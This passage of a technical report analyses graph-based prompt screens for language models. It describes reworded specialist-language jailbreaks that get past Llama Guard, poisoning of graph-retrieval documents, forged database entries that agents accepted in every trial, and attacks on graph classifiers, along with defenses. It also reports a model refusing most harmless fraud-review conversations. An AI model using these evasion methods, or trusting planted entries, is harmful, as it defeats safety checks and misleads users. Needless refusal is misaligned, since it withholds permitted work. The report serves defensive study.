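3. Leave out fields that are empty or carry little information.
4. Train the model on examples in which low scores go with harmless cases and high scores with fraud.

None of these has been fully tested. In a small trial on Qwen, an instruction not to reject routine updates without direct evidence of fraud reduced refusals of harmless prewritten conversations from 85% to 70%, and of single harmless messages from 80% to 60%. The threshold looks promising, given the wide gap between 0.80 and 0.07. But at best it would bring refusals back to the text-only rate, which was already 36%. It also works only if the score is right. An organization that someone had successfully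 framed would have a high score, so the model would see the graph block every time.

### What protects an innocent node

One defense is to ignore suspicious connections instead of punishing whatever they lead to, as Google did when Penguin began to devalue spam. Fercoq's method, MaxRank, calculates which links to ignore. A walker incurs a penalty whenever it visits known spam and earns a reward at trusted pages. It may ignore some of a page's links, but this adds a penalty proportional to the share it ignores. The method looks for the choice of links that gives the lowest average penalty, net of rewards. Without the penalty for ignoring links, the best solution would be to cut all known spam off from trusted pages, which would give no information about the remaining pages.

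When MaxRank caught 80% of all spam in Fercoq's test, 87% of the pages it flagged were spam. That is about one innocent page for every seven spam pages, the reverse of Anti-TrustRank's ratio. The test shows that flagging can be much more accurate, but not that it would stay accurate under attack, because the test didn't include attackers who knew about MaxRank.

Ignoring connections does little to deter attackers, because they lose so little when an attack fails. A site owner who buys links that Google devalues loses the money but can try again. For a shared graph, the company could restore some deterrence by recording who submitted each relation. If a relation turns out to be part of a campaign, the company would penalize the accounts that wrote it, not the substance or group they wrote about. People would then incriminate themselves by what they choose to write, which is the useful property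 of BadRank.

A screen can't apply the same leniency to the user's own request. If someone asks how to make a bomb from fertilizer, the connection between the bomb and the fertilizer is the reason for concern. The company should therefore use separate rules. A maximum suits the relations in the current prompt because it resists dilution. An entity's background score in a shared graph needs a rule that resists framing, such as an average over vetted sources.

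Limiting how many steps a bad score can spread keeps it from reaching too many nodes. If every entity has 20 neighbors, the score can reach up to 20 entities in one step, about 400 in two and about 8,000 in three. But a one-step limit protects only the victim's neighbors, not the victim. Dusting victims were one step from Tornado Cash, and an attacker who writes relations can always place the target one step from something dangerous.

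Separate evidence of innocence can help the victim directly. The dusted wallets, for example, had long histories of ordinary payments, and fertilizer has many uses in gardens and farms. A screen could refuse only when it finds both a dangerous connection and some other sign of bad intent. The current user must not be able to edit the evidence of innocence, or it becomes another form of dilution. A model may also fail to use such evidence. In the fraud study, Qwen made little use of low risk scores, which are evidence of innocence.

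Appeals catch some of the remaining mistakes, but only when someone notices the problem and has a reason to complain. A website owner can see a drop in traffic, and a person knows when their wallet is blocked. No one has a similar stake in the score for fertilizer, and a gardener who gets one strange refusal will probably rephrase the question or use another product. The company would have to look for such errors itself. It could keep a set of harmless prompts about common substances, groups and places, and run them before each update of the graph goes live. If refusals suddenly rose for one entity, an employee could find out which new relations were responsible and who had submitted them. This would work best for well-known entities, because the small towns that are easiest to frame are also the least likely to be in the test set.

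## Errors and tampering in the graph itself

Even a good scoring rule gives bad results if the graph is wrong. In the three-page web from the start of the report, with B as the seed, deleting B's only link cuts the scores of A and C from 0.327 and 0.384 to zero, although neither page has changed. Adding one false link from B to the extra page D raises D's score from zero to 0.12.

In a prompt screen, such errors can arise when a language model extracts the triples, when someone changes a stored graph or its source documents, or when attackers choose their own connections to distort the risk score.

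### Two readings of the same text

A search engine uses a program called a crawler to download web pages. In cloaking, a website sends the crawler one version of a page and human visitors another. The website can recognize the crawler by its network address or the name it gives.

Baoning Wu and Brian Davison measured how common cloaking was in a paper for the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web (AIRWeb 2005). They downloaded 250,000 pages four times each, twice posing as Google's crawler and twice as an ordinary browser, and estimated that about 3% of the pages used cloaking. Among 47,170 pages from Google's top 200 results for popular searches, the figure was about 9%.

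News, advertisements and time stamps change between visits, so the crawler's copy of a page can differ from the browser's copy without any cloaking. Wu and Davison therefore compared two crawler copies with two browser copies, and looked for words that appeared in both copies of one kind and neither of the other. When they flagged pages with more than eight such words, about 90% of the flagged pages used cloaking, but many did so for innocent reasons, such as omitting advertisements from the crawler's copy. In a sample of 100 flagged pages, they judged 33 manipulative and 35 acceptable, and couldn't decide about the other 32.

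If the model that answers a prompt can interpret a dangerous request but the model that extracts the triples can't, the effect resembles cloaking, even though both models receive the same text. According to Liu and colleagues, who designed KG-DF, attackers often get past entity-recognition software by disguising the wording while keeping the meaning. A monotone score can't help in this case, because the dangerous relation never enters the graph.

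KG-DF therefore uses a language model to pick out keywords. In its designers' tests, a standard entity recognizer produced keywords that were 67% similar to the original prompt, and 6% of attacks succeeded. With each of three language models, similarity was 83% to 88%, and 0% to 3% of attacks succeeded. Better extraction seems to help, but the tests used ordinary jailbreaks, not prompts written to mislead the extractor.

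Extractors also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Suppose an extractor finds 95% of the relations in a text, and the screen can recognize a dangerous request only if three particular relations are all in the graph. If the misses are independent, the extractor finds all three 86% of the time. Errors can also make harmless text look dangerous. An extractor that turns "never heat a sealed can" into (person, heats, sealed can) drops the "never" that made the sentence a warning.

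### Harmful requests in specialist language

A screen can also extract every relation correctly and still miss the danger. In *StealthGraph*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a knowledge graph to produce test prompts, not to screen them. They took concepts in medicine, finance, law and education from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write harmful requests about them. The model then reworded the requests in indirect, technical language, and another model checked that the harmful purpose remained.

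The table shows how often the requests produced harmful answers and how often they got past Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The six earlier models include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three later ones are Qwen3.5-Plus, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Requests | Six earlier models | Three later models | Missed by Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 15% | 5% | 13.5% |
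| Reworded | 62% | 17% | 52% |
| Reworded, and already successful against another model | 85% | 26.5% | 75% |

The later models did much better, but rewording still more than tripled the share of harmful answers. The last row overstates the danger of a typical rewording, because Zheng and colleagues selected prompts that had already worked. Llama Guard's results depend heavily on the test. It missed 57.5% and 59% of the requests in two public collections without this kind of rewording, so the 13.5% doesn't mean that it catches nearly all plain requests.

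Zheng and colleagues conclude that requests phrased using specialist knowledge are harder to detect and closer to real threats. They didn't test a graph-based screen, but the problem probably applies to one. A classifier that scores each triple separately may give a technical term a low risk score because it looks neutral, and propagation would then spread that score. A stored graph could help if it linked technical terms to their everyday names, as with the aliases discussed earlier.

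Training on reworded requests also helps. Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to refuse 200 harmful requests, then tested it on the hardest group in the table. After training on explicit requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, 55.5% of the test prompts still worked, compared with 12% after training on reworded requests. The model's general knowledge fell by a similar amount with every training set. The researchers don't report how often it refused harmless specialist questions that share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones, such as a pharmacist's questions about overdoses.

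### A few changed words

In graph-based retrieval, an AI system looks up facts in a stored graph before it answers. A language model builds the graph by extracting triples from a collection of documents and joining them, then writes summaries of the graph's closely connected parts. The system gives the answering model whichever summaries seem relevant to a question. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if someone edits the documents before the graph is built.

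One attack changed 60 of the 134,072 words in a copy of a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the share of correct answers fell from 95% to 50%. The edits made it harder for the model extracting entities and relations to tell when two mentions referred to the same thing, so one entity could end up as several unconnected nodes. The graph's size barely changed, going from 347 to 327 entities and from 379 to 390 relations, but only 28% of the original relations remained. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85%.

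Another attack, aimed at particular questions, produced the wrong answer the researchers wanted about 91% of the time, averaged over three texts, and typically required rewriting only three passages. Three automatic detectors that examined the text found almost none of the changes in either attack, with F1 scores of at most 0.13.

The tests were small, with 20 to 30 questions per document, so each question counted for 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers also didn't compare two graphs extracted from the same unedited text. A language model may extract different triples on a second attempt, so some of the lost relations may be due to ordinary variation. Wu and Davison avoided this problem by downloading each page several times. The drop in accuracy is better evidence because it can be compared with the effect of the synonym attack.

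Wen and colleagues attacked fact retrieval rather than risk scoring, but their results suggest that a risk graph built from documents that outsiders can edit would be vulnerable to small changes. For example, an edit could lead the extractor to create separate nodes for a poison's chemical name and its common name, with the same effect as an alias. A screen that takes the maximum will still catch a prompt if one of its relations already has a risk of 0.9, however badly the stored graph has fragmented, so the results don't imply that a screen would miss half of all dangerous prompts.

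### Agents that trust false entries

An attacker with access to the database can skip the documents and write false entries directly. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a graph of about 42 million nodes describing a company's software. AI agents used the graph to answer programmers' questions, connecting through a shared login that allowed changes as well as searches, so any logged-in user could add entries.

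In the main test, the researchers added three entries describing a safety check that didn't exist in the software. They asked agents whether the software had protection against a common attack on databases. Before the change, the agent correctly answered that it couldn't confirm any protection. Afterward, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the false information in all 269 valid trials. In a second test, with a fake software package, they did so in all 270.

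Three of the models trusted the false entries far less often, between 3% and 55% of the time, when asked for a general analysis instead of a yes-or-no answer. The 100% figure also includes six hesitant answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and without them that model's rate would be 80%. All nine models are now older, so current ones may behave differently.

Forged entries also had to look plausible. All three models that the researchers tested on this rejected ones with suspicious names but accepted ones that followed the company's naming conventions. Models rejected most recommendations to use obviously insecure code, whatever the graph contained.

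GPT-5.1 always relied on the false data when it came from a database search, but never when the researchers pasted it into the user's message. A company that tests its screen by pasting graph data into prompts could therefore get a misleading result if the finished system uses a search tool.

This study concerns agents' reasoning, and its trust rates don't measure how much a risk score would change. A scoring formula can't doubt an entry, so if someone changes a stored risk from 0.9 to 0.1, the formula uses 0.1. The study is more relevant to systems like KG-DF, in which a language model reads an entry from the graph before deciding whether to answer. Even there the attack would differ, because the attacker would normally want to remove a warning, not add a false fact about software.

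### Attacks that choose their connections

Attackers can also mislead a classifier without breaking into its database, by choosing which connections to make. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, studied a kind of classifier that companies were already using to find malware and fake accounts. In the version they attacked, known bad nodes start with a positive score, known good ones with an equal negative score, and all others with zero. The rule is

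score of a node = its starting score + w × the sum of its neighbors' scores

where w is the same for every edge. The computer repeats this until the scores settle, and treats a node as harmless if its final score is negative.

Suppose w is 0.1 and the starting scores are 0.5 for known bad accounts and −0.5 for known good ones. An unlabeled account linked only to two known bad accounts gets a score of 0.10. If it adds links to three known good accounts, its score falls to −0.05 and the classifier accepts it.

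Wang and Gong weighted each possible change to the graph by its difficulty, since linking two of your own fake accounts is easier than taking over a stranger's account. They searched for the least difficult set of added and deleted edges that would hide the attacker's nodes. In many tests, the share of these nodes that the classifier missed rose from zero to over 90%. The attack still worked when the attacker knew only 20% of the graph and didn't know the classifier's settings or labeled examples. The same changes also misled random-walk classifiers and several graph neural networks.

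Later that year, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) showed in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* how to calculate the worst that such an attacker can do to some classifiers. Their method covers classifiers that combine evidence from many nodes using PageRank seeded only at the node being classified. The defender specifies which edges an attacker could add or remove and sets a limit on the number of changes. If no permitted set of changes can alter a node's classification, the method certifies that classification as robust.

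For example, suppose a positive number is evidence that an entity is dangerous and a negative one that it is harmless. Entity T has evidence of 0.2 and links to X, which has 0.6 and links back. The total for T is the average of the entities' evidence, weighted by the time the walker spends at each. An attacker can add links from T to other entities, each with evidence of −0.6 and a link back to T. At c = 0.85, the totals are as follows.

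| Links the attacker adds | Total evidence for T | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.384 | Dangerous |
| 1 | 0.108 | Dangerous |
| 2 | 0.016 | Dangerous |
| 3 | −0.030 | Harmless |

The classification of T is therefore safe against two added links but not three.

Real graphs allow far too many combinations of changes to try one by one. Bojchevski and Günnemann found an efficient way to calculate the exact worst case when only the number of changes at each node is limited. Their method builds on Fercoq's earlier work on MaxRank. If the total number of changes is also limited, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The defender then has to use a cautious estimate, which may fail to guarantee some classifications that are in fact safe.

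A company that lets users add to a shared graph could calculate the worst case exactly if it limits how many new links can leave each entity and its scoring rule is of the right type. If it limits only the total number of new links, it would have to use the estimate. Neither guarantee is much use for a graph built from one prompt, because the user can add as many relations as fit in the prompt.

*Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (2023) still uses this worst-case calculation to measure robustness, but the calculation doesn't make a classifier more robust. Bojchevski and Günnemann also trained classifiers to have more guaranteed nodes, yet in the 2026 fraud tests described earlier, attacks on links still often made graph-based detectors perform worse than detectors without a graph.

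### When manipulation is provably hard

Researchers have proved that planning the best attack on one reputation system, the Fairness-Goodness algorithm from 2016, is hard. Users rate each other from −1 to 1, and the algorithm gives each user a goodness score and a fairness score. Goodness is the average of the ratings a user receives, each multiplied by the rater's fairness. Fairness starts at 1 and falls as the user's ratings of other people get further from those people's goodness.

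*On Manipulating Weight Predictions in Signed Weighted Networks* (Lizurej, Michalak and Dziembowski, 2023) gives an example in which everyone starts with perfect scores. A new user gives the worst possible rating to someone with two perfect ratings, and the victim's goodness falls from 1 to 0.4. A plain average would be 0.33, so the fairness scores help only a little. The attacker can instead rate a third person badly, which makes one of the victim's supporters look like an unfair judge. This indirect attack lowers the victim's goodness only to 0.83.

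Lizurej and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether attackers with a limited number of ratings can push every member of a target group below a chosen score. But damaging one person directly is easy. If a victim has eight ratings and a goodness of 0.5, nine reasonably trusted attackers can lower that goodness to zero or below.

Indirect attacks are usually weak. In simulations with up to seven attackers on ratings from Bitcoin OTC, a cryptocurrency trading platform, direct attacks lowered the victim's goodness by 0.2 to 1.2 on average, and indirect ones by less than 0.05. The researchers then tried a better indirect method on three networks, with 20 added ratings and victims who seemed especially vulnerable. It lowered goodness by a median of 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the network, but by 0.3 in the worst case.

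The hardness result therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies to finding the best attack in every possible network, while a real attacker needs only one that works well enough. The weakness of indirect attacks helps defenders more in a marketplace, where people may have to buy something before they can rate the seller. It doesn't help much in a shared entity-relation graph, because anyone can attack an entity directly by mentioning it.

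### Checking entries against other evidence

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested or assessed several defenses against false entries.

| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructions to verify all search results | No effect |
| Asking the model to reconsider its evidence in general terms | Models doubted 73% to 100% of false data, and genuine data just as often |
| Asking whether a particular entry could be fake | Models doubted the entry in 97% to 100% of trials |
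| Showing earlier and current versions of the graph | Exposed new entries, but models still trusted changes to an old entry 97% to 100% of the time |
| A second source that contradicts the graph | Trust fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% |
| Read-only access for agents | Stops changes through the agents' connection |

Asking about a particular entry worked well, but the defender has to know which entry to suspect. Using a second source doesn't require that knowledge. The second source in this test was a search of the actual software, which found no trace of the safety check. The test covered only three models, with ten trials each, and the contradiction was unusually clear. In another test, the second source merely lacked any record of the safety check, and the agent made up a reason for the gap.

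The sources also have to be independent. If two websites each have a 1% chance of containing a particular false statement, the chance that both do is 0.01%, but only if neither copied from the other or from a common source. A company would have to require confirmation both for entries that lower a risk and for those that raise it. Otherwise attackers could exploit the weaker check to hide a danger or make something harmless look dangerous.

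Recording where each triple came from makes it easier to find and remove bad ones. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose adding a digital signature that links each entry to the document or authorized change behind it. They haven't tested this, but it should reveal when someone edits the database directly, because the edited entry would no longer match its signature. It wouldn't stop the attack that Wen and colleagues tested, because if someone changes a Wikipedia article and the company's own software extracts a false triple from it, that triple would still have a valid signature.

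### Checking how the screen reads a prompt

Signatures and second sources protect a stored graph, but a misread prompt needs a different check. The screen could have the answering model list the relations in the prompt, then compare that list with the extractor's. As in cloaking detection, the comparison would need a baseline for ordinary variation, so each model should list the relations twice. A relation that appears in both of the answering model's lists and neither of the extractor's would be a reason for concern.

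Nobody appears to have tested this on a prompt screen, and most disagreements would probably be innocent. Only a third of the cloaked pages in Wu and Davison's sample were clearly manipulative, so a disagreement should lead to a closer look rather than a refusal. The extra readings also take time. KG-DF already took 7.1 seconds per prompt in its designers' tests, compared with 2.5 seconds for the simpler Self-Reminder. If the same model does both jobs, it may also make the same mistake twice.

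The model's answer also shows how it understood the prompt. Wu and Davison mention a patent application that proposed a similar check for cloaking, in which users' browsers would report to the search engine what they had received. Anthropic's newer classifiers examine the request and the answer together, so they can use this evidence without extracting a second graph.

A company can also run a classifier on the original text, which still contains anything the extractor leaves out, and investigate when either the classifier or the graph raises an alarm. Suppose each method misses 52% of reworded requests, as Llama Guard did. Together they would miss 27% if their mistakes were independent, and 52% if they missed the same requests. The actual figure is probably in between, since specialist vocabulary can mislead both. Using both methods can also increase false alarms. If each flags 4% of harmless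 prompts, together they could flag as many as 8%.

Restricting who can write to a stored graph takes fewer resources than most of these checks and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A screen needs only read access to its library while it checks prompts. Attackers could still tamper with the library by other routes, such as the software that imports new documents or an administrator's stolen password, so the company also has to review what comes in through them. The restriction doesn't help with a graph built from a single prompt, because the person being checked writes all of the text.
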